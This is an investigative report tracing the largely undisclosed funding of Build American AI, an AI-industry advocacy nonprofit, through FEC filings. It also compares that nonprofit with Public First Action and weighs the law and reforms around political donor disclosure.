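Build American AI almost certainly paid for the influencer campaign, but the public doesn't know who supplied most of the nonprofit's money. The only donor on record is Leading the Future, which gave it $500,000 in October 2025. By August 2026, Build American AI had about $50 million. Federal filings imply that at least $30 million of that, and probably nearly all of it, did not come through the network's super PACs.

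### From donor to creator

The nonprofit used donors' money to pay the agency SM4, which then paid creators for the videos. There is good evidence for the payments to creators but poor evidence for the donations.

| Payment | Evidence | Strength | Still unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SM4 to creators | Offers to a Wired reporter and several creators, and two posts labeled as ads | Strong | How many creators took the money, and how much they got |
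| Build American AI to SM4 | The nonprofit's briefing document and sample script | Strong | The contract and the total cost |
| Leading the Future to Build American AI | An itemized payment in an FEC report | Conclusive | What the money paid for |
| Other donors to Build American AI | The nonprofit's $50 million in cash | Strong that such donors exist | Who they are |

An offer doesn't prove that an influencer was paid, and nobody has published an invoice or a contract. But Megan Linke and Uche Madson labeled their posts as ads, so someone presumably paid them. IBTimes UK mentions "agencies", in the plural, so a firm other than SM4 may have handled some of the deals.

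The evidence that Build American AI was the client comes from its own documents. It supplied the script for the China videos and a briefing on the creators it wanted, and an organization that briefs an agency usually also pays it. Leading the Future could have paid the agency, SM4, instead. Its reports list no payment to SM4, but they only run through March 2026, and the known posts and offers date from April and May. About three-quarters of the super PAC's $891,000 in running costs up to March went to Prusik Partners, a Nevada firm, mostly for consulting and legal fees. The rest went to polling, compliance work, lawyers and insurance.

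Even a complete list of donors wouldn't show whose money paid for a particular video, because the nonprofit presumably keeps most of its donations in one pool. If it had raised $25 million by the spring of 2026, Leading the Future's $500,000 would be 2 percent of the total, or $100 of a $5,000 video. A donor could have given money specifically for influencers, but probably only the nonprofit's internal records would show that.

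### What Leading the Future gave

News reports conflict on how much the super PAC Leading the Future gave Build American AI in 2025. NOTUS's wording suggests $5 million, while Transformer read the FEC data as showing $500,000.

The super PAC paid out only $11 million that year, and $10 million of it went to Think Big and American Mission. The remaining $1 million is too little to cover a further $5 million.

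The itemized filing confirms Transformer's reading. The last page of Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August 15 to December 31, 2025, lists a single "donation" of $500,000 to Build American AI, dated October 9. The remaining $539,000 went to running costs. The donation is easy to miss because the super PAC reported it under "other disbursements" rather than with its contributions to political committees. Transformer's tracker, for example, lists only the transfers to super PACs.

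The payment came 20 days before Axios reported that Build American AI was about to launch, so it was probably startup money. It would have covered only 5 percent of the $10 million the group planned to spend on ads by the spring, so Build American AI must have had other donors, or expected to find some, from the beginning.

The filing also shows that Leading the Future had received all of its 2025 contributions by September 12, so the $500,000 it gave Build American AI came from those gifts. Half of the total came from A16Z Capital Management, LLC, which the filing treats as a partnership, attributing $12.5 million each to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The Brockmans gave almost all of the other half, and Perplexity gave 0.2 percent of the total. If the $500,000 is divided in the same proportions, about $250,000 came from A16Z Capital Management, about $250,000 from the Brockmans and $1,000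 from Perplexity. These are the only original sources of Build American AI's money that the public can trace.

The filings for 2026 show no further payment to the nonprofit, although they are less complete for the later months.

| Period | Raised | To Think Big and American Mission | To Build American AI | Other spending | Cash at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 15 to December 31, 2025 | $50.3 million | $10 million | $500,000 | $0.5 million | $39.3 million |
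| January to March 2026 | $25.2 million | $10 million | None | $3.4 million | $51.1 million |
| April to June 2026 | Probably very little | $20 million | Probably none | Probably very little | $31.5 million |

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) itemizes no payment to Build American AI from January to March. The $3.4 million in other spending consisted of the transfer to American Mission Florida and about $350,000 in running costs. The super PAC's only income besides the Andreessen Horowitz gift was bank interest.

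The balances Axios reported for April to June suggest that Leading the Future gave Build American AI little or nothing in those months, because its transfers to Think Big and American Mission account for the whole drop in its cash. It could have given the nonprofit several million dollars only if new donors had replaced the money, and no tracker shows a large new donor in that period.

The months after June are harder to check. The day before the midterms, the research group Bellingcat published *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), which put Leading the Future's total payments at about $52 million. The payments described above total $44.4 million, which leaves about $7.6 million. Think Big reported getting another $4.5 million from the super PAC by mid-October, which may account for much of the remainder, but some of it could have gone to Build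 American AI.

Koltai's figure for the money coming into the super PAC is less reliable. She writes that FEC filings show $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders, but the real total is $75 million. The filings list each $25 million payment from A16Z Capital Management twice, once in full and once as two $12.5 million shares for the founders. Adding all these lines to the Brockmans' $25 million gives exactly $125 million. The error matters because an extra $50 million in the super PAC would have been enough to explain everything the nonprofit had in the bank.

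### Where did the $50 million come from?

Axios reported in August 2026 that Build American AI had about $50 million in cash on hand. The figure probably came from the group, and no public filing confirms it. It deserves some caution because the network's fundraising totals seem to have included unpaid pledges, and because a group that wants to impress legislators benefits from looking rich. But "cash on hand" normally means money already in the bank.

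Leading the Future could have supplied at most about 16 percent of the $50 million. Even if the super PAC gave the nonprofit all of the unexplained $7.6 million, its total contribution would be $8.1 million.

Think Big and American Mission could also have passed money to the nonprofit. Together they took in about $45 million, including small gifts from outside donors, and Citation Needed counts $35 million in spending on ads and other independent expenditures. Nothing suggests that they gave the remaining $10 million to Build American AI, but even if they did and had no other expenses, less than $20 million in total could have come through the network's super PACs. If the $50 million figure is right, at least $30 million must have reached the nonprofit in some other way.

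Much of that money probably arrived in 2026. Organizations outside the network's federal filings held about $20 million at the end of 2025, so Build American AI had at most that much if the network's statement about its cash was accurate. To reach $50 million by late August, it had to raise at least $30 million in eight months, plus whatever it spent on sign-up ads, influencers and staff. Over the same period, the super PAC reported one large gift, the $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz in February.

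The nonprofit was therefore still raising a lot of money when donations to the super PAC had nearly stopped. Donors may have preferred to give privately once the super PAC became controversial, or they may have promised the nonprofit money from the start and paid it in stages.

Looking up Leading the Future's donors won't reveal who funds Build American AI. Transformer introduced the nonprofit as "funded by industry-backed super PAC Leading the Future", which is accurate but could mislead readers, because the documented $500,000 from the super PAC is 1 percent of what Build American AI later had in the bank. The same people may well have given to both organizations, but the super PAC's filings can't show whether they did.

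### Does the nonprofit explain the missing $64 million?

Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April 2026 that they had raised more than $140 million, about $64 million more than the gifts from outside donors listed in FEC reports. Build American AI's money adds up to about $61 million, close to that difference: $50 million in cash, $10 million for an ad campaign it had announced, and $500,000 to $600,000 already spent on ads for sign-ups. Salaries and influencer payments could account for another few million.

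The match is suggestive, but the $64 million is based on the network's claims in April, while the $50 million was in the bank in August. Money that arrived in May or later can't explain a gap that already existed in April.

If the network counted the Brockmans' unpaid $25 million in April, only about $39 million of the gap was left for the nonprofits and everything else. Build American AI would then have needed to raise about $22 million between April and August to reach $61 million. That is plausible, but the close match would then be a coincidence.

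The sum is also uncertain because the $10 million was an announced budget, and no public record shows how much of it the nonprofit spent. The network has referred to more than one nonprofit, so another organization may hold some of the money or have passed it on to Build American AI. The comparison suggests that direct gifts to nonprofits make up a large part of the gap, but it doesn't show that Build American AI received all of them.

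### Building the Future

Build American AI's own super PAC, Building the Future, could also help identify a donor. When the nonprofit announced it in August 2026, the group told Axios it was focusing on issues for now, not specific races. By mid-October, Building the Future was running ads.

Transformer's tracker shows that the super PAC had raised and spent nothing by September 30. It then spent $2.51 million supporting Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, the only candidate it backed. According to Citation Needed, the whole network spent $5.2 million on Graham, so roughly half of that came from this super PAC, which has no known donors.

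The timing kept voters from learning where that money came from. A super PAC's last regular report before the November 3 election covered money received through October 14. A donor who gave on October 15 would not appear until the post-election report, due on December 3. Building the Future could also have bought the ads on credit and raised the money later. It had to report the ads within a day or two, so the public could still see what it was spending.

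In early December, Citation Needed and Transformer's tracker both still showed $0 in donations to Building the Future. Citation Needed writes that all the network's committees draw on "the same core backers", but for a committee with no recorded receipts, that is still at most a reasonable guess. Political Wire's *Darline Graham Gets Help From the Data Center Industry* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the data center industry was "starting to spend money on elections for the first time", but the excerpt named no company that had given money.

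The post-election report should name the donor. If Leading the Future paid, anyone could trace the money to Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans and Perplexity. If a data center company gave directly, the public would learn of a new backer of the network. That company might also have given to Build American AI, but the report wouldn't prove it.

Build American AI seems quite likely to have paid, since it created the super PAC and had plenty of cash. If it did, the report would name the nonprofit but normally not the people who supplied the money. The $2.51 million would be about 5 percent of the nonprofit's cash in August and could have come from any of its donors.

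Koltai found that FEC filings for the rival Public First network list $15.4 million from its nonprofit, Public First Action, to the super PAC that supports Democrats, and $7.9 million to the one that supports Republicans. Readers can connect much of this money to Anthropic because the company announced its gifts to the nonprofit. Nobody has announced a gift to Build American AI.

### Possible funders, ranked by evidence

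Leading the Future is the only confirmed donor. Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans and Perplexity are confirmed indirect sources, but only for their shares of the $500,000. Several other people and companies could have given directly, and the evidence about them varies a lot.

Nathan Leamer said OpenAI was one of four entities funding the project. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny this, and no record supports it.

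Leamer may have been describing the super PAC's donors. Its filing for 2025 lists four contributors: A16Z Capital Management (counted once), Perplexity, Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman. Two of the four are companies, and Greg Brockman's entry gives OpenAI as his employer, which would help explain why Leamer also mentioned "corporate funders". The match is far from perfect, since it counts a married couple as two entities. This reading also wouldn't answer the question Leamer seemed to be addressing, because the four contributors' gifts to the super PAC account for only $500,000 of the nonprofit's money.

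Andreessen Horowitz and its founders are the most plausible source of a large direct gift to Build American AI. They are the super PAC's largest donors and have long opposed state-by-state regulation. But the evidence is weaker than for OpenAI, because no one at the nonprofit has publicly named them as direct donors. A person who has openly given $25 million also has less need to give privately, though some donors do both.

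The Brockmans seem less likely to have paid, given OpenAI's denial on their behalf and Greg Brockman's message to staff in June. They could have made a direct gift before then, but there is no evidence that they did.

Data center builders and the companies that rely on them have an obvious interest in Build American AI's newest campaign, which is about data centers. That interest better explains money that arrived in the summer of 2026 than the funding for the influencer videos, which were about American AI and China and came out months before the group announced the newer campaign. No record or statement identifies any of these companies as a donor.

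The evidence that Ronald Conway or Joe Lonsdale paid for Build American AI is weaker still. Conway gave to the network's super PACs, as did Lonsdale's company, but those gifts don't show that either man funded the nonprofit. There is no record of Palantir giving even to the super PACs.

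## Is this secrecy unusual, is it defensible, and can it be challenged?

Secrecy like Build American AI's is common in US politics. Public First Action, the nonprofit on the other side of the fight over AI regulation, doesn't name most of its donors either, although its largest known donor, Anthropic, announced its own gifts. The argument for donor privacy is weak when a donor is rich and stands to profit from the policy the ads promote, but US courts have been wary of forcing groups that run issue ads to say who funds them. A complaint before the FEC accuses two of Leading the Future's super PACs of hiding which companies they paid, but even if it succeeds, it won't reveal who funds Build American AI.

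### Other groups with hidden backers

In May 2026, the Center for Democratic Priorities bought $5 million in television ads supporting Haley Stevens, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan. The group was seven months old and had no history in the state's politics. Suspicion fell on the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC because the Center had bought the ads through a consulting firm that an AIPAC-affiliated super PAC also used, according to The Intercept's *We Tracked the Front Groups Fueling the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

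Around the same time, Lead Left PAC spent more than $2 million on Democratic primaries in Pennsylvania, Nebraska and Texas without having disclosed any donors. Its address was a virtual mailbox at a Staples store. Its website's metadata contained a reference to the main Republican fundraising platform, one clue to who was behind the PAC, according to NOTUS's *Watchdog Files Federal Complaint Over Liberal-Backing Super PAC With Republican Ties*.

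Build American AI is more open than either of these groups. Its executive director speaks to reporters, it announces its campaigns, and anyone can find its ties to Leading the Future. Its $50 million isn't a record, since Building America's Future raised nearly twice as much in 2024, mostly from one anonymous donor. The influencer posts are more unusual because Megan Linke's and Uche Madson's followers weren't told which group paid for them, whereas the Michigan television ads had to name the group that bought them.

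### The nonprofit on the other side

Public First Action is also a 501(c)(4). It campaigns for AI safeguards, opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger ones, and has three super PACs, one for each party and one bipartisan. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that it was giving the group $20 million. On July 21, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million, for a total of $40 million.

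In the July announcement, Anthropic said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action could not use them to influence any candidate's election. The company hadn't mentioned this restriction in February, though it did say the group would "support public education about AI". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the first gift as election money. Anthropic may have imposed the restriction from the start, but the only evidence for this is its own July statement.

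The restriction matters because Public First Action gave its three super PACs $24.3 million, by Koltai's count. If the group kept to the restriction, none of that money came from Anthropic, and the public doesn't know whose it was. Many people would assume it was Anthropic's.

The group had enough money from other donors to pay for this. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group said on June 30 it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so about $60 million came from others. The total may include gifts to the super PACs, whose donors are public. Axios reported that the bipartisan super PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The donors of most of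 the $60 million have not been publicly identified.

Anthropic's gifts can help the group's election work even if the super PACs never receive the money. When Anthropic pays for policy ads, the group can spend other donors' money on elections. The gifts also increase how much election spending the tax limit allows, since spending $40 million on public education lets the group spend nearly $40 million on elections.

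The table applies the same questions to both nonprofits.

| Question | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much money is known? | About $50 million in the bank in August 2026 | About $100 million raised by late July 2026, possibly including its super PACs |
| How much of it came from a known donor? | $500,000 | $40 million |
| Why is that donor known? | Leading the Future had to report the payment | Anthropic chose to announce its gifts |
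| Has the nonprofit funded super PACs? | Possibly Building the Future | Yes, $24.3 million |
| Has it published a full list of donors? | Apparently not | Apparently not |

The public knows the source of about 40 percent of Public First Action's money and about 1 percent of Build American AI's. Anthropic deserves the credit for that difference, since Public First Action hasn't named its other large donors.

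The comparison looks different for election spending. Named people gave nearly all the money that Leading the Future and its two main super PACs spent on candidates, while Public First Action put $24.3 million into super PACs without naming the donors. Someone who mainly objects to dark money in elections has a stronger case against Public First Action, at least until Building the Future reveals who paid for its ads in South Carolina.

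Anthropic also has a financial interest in the policies it is paying to promote. It wants tighter controls on exports of AI chips and a crackdown on "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of someone else's, and both would help protect it from Chinese competitors. Anthropic says the policies aren't for its own benefit, because good regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. That is a fair point about transparency rules, which would cost it money. People can weigh Anthropic's interest against its arguments because it put its name on the gifts.

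### The case for donor privacy

The main legal argument for donor privacy comes from the civil rights movement. In the 1950s, Alabama demanded a list of the NAACP's members in the state. Some members had already lost their jobs or faced threats of violence after their names became public. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) that the group could keep its list private, because people can't associate freely if joining a group puts them in danger.

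The Court extended this protection in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give its attorney general Schedule B of their tax returns, which names their major donors. The state was supposed to keep the forms confidential but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online. The Court voted 6–3 to strike down the requirement for all charities, including those whose donors had never been threatened. It found that California collected far more names than it needed, since it seldom used them to investigate fraud.

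An AI investor who gives $10 million for ads against state AI laws is much safer than an NAACP member was in 1950s Alabama, but still has some reason to want privacy. Rich people receive threats, and a company may worry about antagonizing officials who regulate it or award it contracts.

Donors to Leading the Future gave publicly, so their experience is a partial test of whether disclosure harms donors. The best-documented consequence was that OpenAI employees criticized Greg Brockman, who later told them that he and his wife had no plans to give more. His colleagues were objecting to what they saw as a conflict of interest. Such criticism is a normal consequence of taking part in politics and isn't comparable to losing a job or facing violence, though a defender of privacy could fairly argue that publicity reduced political speech.

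Some people who might give to Public First Action have a better claim to privacy. An engineer at an AI company who wants stricter rules could reasonably worry that donating would hurt their career. Axios reported that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to the group's bipartisan super PAC, which had to disclose their names. Others may have avoided disclosure by giving to the nonprofit instead, or by not giving at all. A law that required disclosure only for very large gifts would protect many of these people.

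### The case for disclosure

In *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling that opened the way for super PACs, eight of the nine justices also voted to uphold disclosure rules. The Court said transparency helps voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages." The case involved ads for a film critical of Hillary Clinton, and the Court held that the sponsor had to disclose its funding even if the ads didn't urge a vote against her. It said a group could be exempt if it showed that its donors would probably face threats, harassment or reprisals. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented on this point, thought that exemption too weak and cited the harassment of people who had donated to a 2008 campaign against same-sex marriage in California.

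Campaign Legal Center argues more broadly that a few AI companies and investors are drowning out the public in the debate over how to regulate their own industry, and that stronger disclosure rules would make it easier to "follow the money". It counts Anthropic among these donors, so its argument applies to both sides.

How much a donor's name helps viewers depends on the message. If an ad cites a figure for the tax revenue from a data center, viewers can check the figure no matter who paid. But the script for the China videos relied on viewers trusting a mother's word, and they would reasonably be more skeptical if they knew an AI investor had paid for the video.

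The case for disclosure is stronger for a $10 million donor with a financial stake in the policy, because the stake is useful information for viewers. An exemption could protect any donor who faces real danger. The same standard applies to the unnamed donors who gave Public First Action millions, since some of them may own shares in Anthropic or have other interests in AI regulation.

The law is less favorable to disclosure than this comparison suggests. *Citizens United* was about ads that named a candidate shortly before an election. In 2019, in *Citizens Union v. Attorney General of New York*, a federal court struck down a broader New York law that required 501(c)(4)s to name large donors if they spent more than $10,000 a year on certain messages about legislation or elected officials' positions. The court found that the state's interest in informing voters was much weaker for messages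 unconnected to an election. A law that covered lifestyle influencers praising American AI would be even harder to defend.

### The complaint about two Delaware companies

Of the network's secretive practices, only its payments to vendors are known to have led to a formal complaint. On May 5, 2026, Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint with the FEC against Think Big and American Mission. Think Big had spent $6.7 million by then and reported paying 96.8 percent of it to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had spent $4.4 million and reported paying about 94 percent of it to Summit Ridge Media Group. Together, the two companies received more than $10.5 million.

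Both companies were registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025. They use mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and neither has a website. Campaign Legal Center found only one other client for either company: American Mission Florida, the network's own state committee. Yet American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television and digital ads, text messages, consulting, website services and even banking fees.

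A super PAC must report whom it pays and what for. If it hires an ordinary agency, it usually doesn't have to list the agency's subcontractors. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge are extensions of the super PACs rather than ordinary agencies. If so, the super PACs had to report the businesses that did the work.

The companies probably passed most of the money on, since a new firm with no website and almost no clients is unlikely to have produced and placed millions of dollars' worth of ads by itself. It is less clear why the super PACs would want to hide their vendors. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that the vendors may have wanted to avoid bad publicity for opposing AI regulation. They may also have worried about working for a network that supports both parties, because politicians often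 expect consultants to choose a side.

This practice isn't unique to AI groups. Campaign Legal Center filed similar complaints about Lead Left PAC and about Brandon Herrera, a Texas congressional candidate. Herrera's 2026 campaign reported paying more than 99 percent of its money to a firm that doesn't appear in any state's corporate records.

Campaign Legal Center's allegation is about vendors. It doesn't accuse Think Big or American Mission of hiding their donors, and its complaint mentions Build American AI only as background, without accusing it of breaking any law. The complaint overstates the investors' gifts as more than $125 million instead of about $75 million, through the same double counting that inflated Koltai's figure, but this doesn't affect the allegation.

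The payments continued after May. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, reported a later total of more than $30 million. That figure is plausible because the two super PACs made about $35 million in independent expenditures overall.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) covered the allegations the day after the filing, but neither super PAC seems to have answered them in public. They may have replied privately to the FEC, which keeps its cases confidential until it closes them.

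If Campaign Legal Center wins, the public should learn who made and placed the network's election ads. That could show whether Targeted Victory or another firm connected to the network's leaders was involved. The public still wouldn't learn who gave money to Build American AI, or how much the nonprofit paid the agency SM4.

### Why a decision may take years

The FEC has six seats and needs four commissioners to hold a meeting, open an investigation or penalize anyone. It lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, and by December 2026 it had only two commissioners, both Democrats. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that more than 300 cases had built up, nearly a third of them close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties. The agency's staff kept publishing financial reports, which is how the public knows who funded Leading the Future,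 but the commissioners could not act on suspected violations.

The FEC may soon regain its quorum. President Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026, and the Senate planned to vote on them on the evening of December 7. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that morning that the Senate was likely to confirm them. Republicans had a strong reason to hurry because Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

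Even with a quorum, the FEC may not decide the case soon. It would have two commissioners from each party, and enforcement takes four votes, so any one commissioner could block it. The agency has also lost many experienced staff. The commissioners will probably start with cases that are about to expire, and claims over the super PACs' payments to the Delaware companies won't begin to expire until late 2030.

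The FEC was also slow before it lost its quorum. In May 2020, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint about Big Tent Project Fund, a nonprofit that had opposed Bernie Sanders in the Democratic presidential primaries. According to a letter from the Federal Election Commission (2025), the commissioners found reason to believe in July 2021 that the group should have registered as a political committee, which would have required it to disclose its donors. The letter closing the matter is dated March 10, 2025, almost five years after the complaint. The Federal Election Commission's *MUR #7735* records that the commissioners voted 5–0 to take no further action on that finding.

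A complaint about Donald Trump's 2020 campaign is closer to the one about the Delaware companies. Campaign Legal Center alleged that Trump's committees had hidden who received hundreds of millions of dollars by paying two firms with links to campaign officials. The group sued the FEC after the agency had left the complaint unresolved for more than 600 days (Campaign Legal Center, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2022). It sued again after the FEC dismissed the complaint (Campaign Legal Center, 2022).

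Such lawsuits are the main recourse when the FEC is unable to act. A person who files a complaint can sue the agency if it hasn't acted within 120 days. If a court rules against the agency and the agency still does nothing, that person can sue the alleged violator. This takes time and money, but Campaign Legal Center has waited longer than 120 days for the FEC to act against Think Big and American Mission.

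The most direct way to get the names of Build American AI's donors would be to file a complaint arguing that it is really a political committee. In January 2026, Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Dark Money Group Illegally Concealed Donors* (2026) made this argument about Conservatives Network, a 501(c)(4) that spent more than $600,000 on an ad supporting a Senate candidate in Missouri and did almost nothing else. The argument would be much harder to make about Build American AI, which mainly runs issue ads. Even if it paid for all of Building the Future's ads, they cost only $2.5 million. Public First Action, which paid $24.3 million to super PACs, is closer to qualifying as a political committee but probably still doesn't.

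### Which reforms would reveal the donors

Most proposed reforms concern elections and would do little to reveal who paid for the influencer videos. In its press release *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, the cross-party reform group Issue One calls on Congress to make political advertisers disclose their donors before Election Day and to apply the same rules to digital and television ads. Whether these changes would cover Build American AI depends on what counts as a political ad.

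The best-known bill, the DISCLOSE Act, would require groups that spend more than $10,000 on elections to name donors who gave $10,000 or more, and would cover money transferred between groups. Senate Republicans have blocked it several times, including in 2022. The bill would probably reveal who supplied the money that Public First Action gave to super PACs, and would do the same for Build American AI if it funded Building the Future. Donors could stay private by prohibiting the group in writing from using their gifts for elections, as Anthropic says it has done.

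Arizona has gone furthest in identifying the original source of political money. Under a law that voters approved in 2022, a group that spends more than $50,000 on a statewide campaign must trace large contributions back to the person or business that first earned the money, even if it passed through several organizations. Such a rule would reveal donors who give to a nonprofit that then gives to a super PAC. But Arizona's law doesn't apply to congressional races or to a video about China that mentions no candidate.

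Delaware also requires outside groups that advertise in its elections to disclose information about themselves. WGMD's *AG Jennings Defeats Koch Billionaire-backed Effort to Upend Delaware’s Election Transparency Laws* (2026) reported in June that the state had defeated a federal lawsuit against the law. The law doesn't require Lantern and Summit Ridge to disclose anything, because registering a company in Delaware isn't advertising in its elections.

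Lobbying law may be a better basis for making Build American AI disclose its donors. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that made lobbyists name their contributors, and said Congress could apply it to organized letter-writing campaigns. Congress replaced that law in 1995 with one that doesn't cover appeals to the public. A law that did could require Build American AI to name the large donors behind its campaign to generate 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices. It might still not apply to the influencer videos, which told viewers that American AI was important but, as far as anyone has reported, didn't ask them to contact Congress.

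Voluntary disclosure would be much quicker. Build American AI and Public First Action could each publish a list of their own large donors at any time, with the donors' permission. Any donor to either group could also announce the gift, as Anthropic did.
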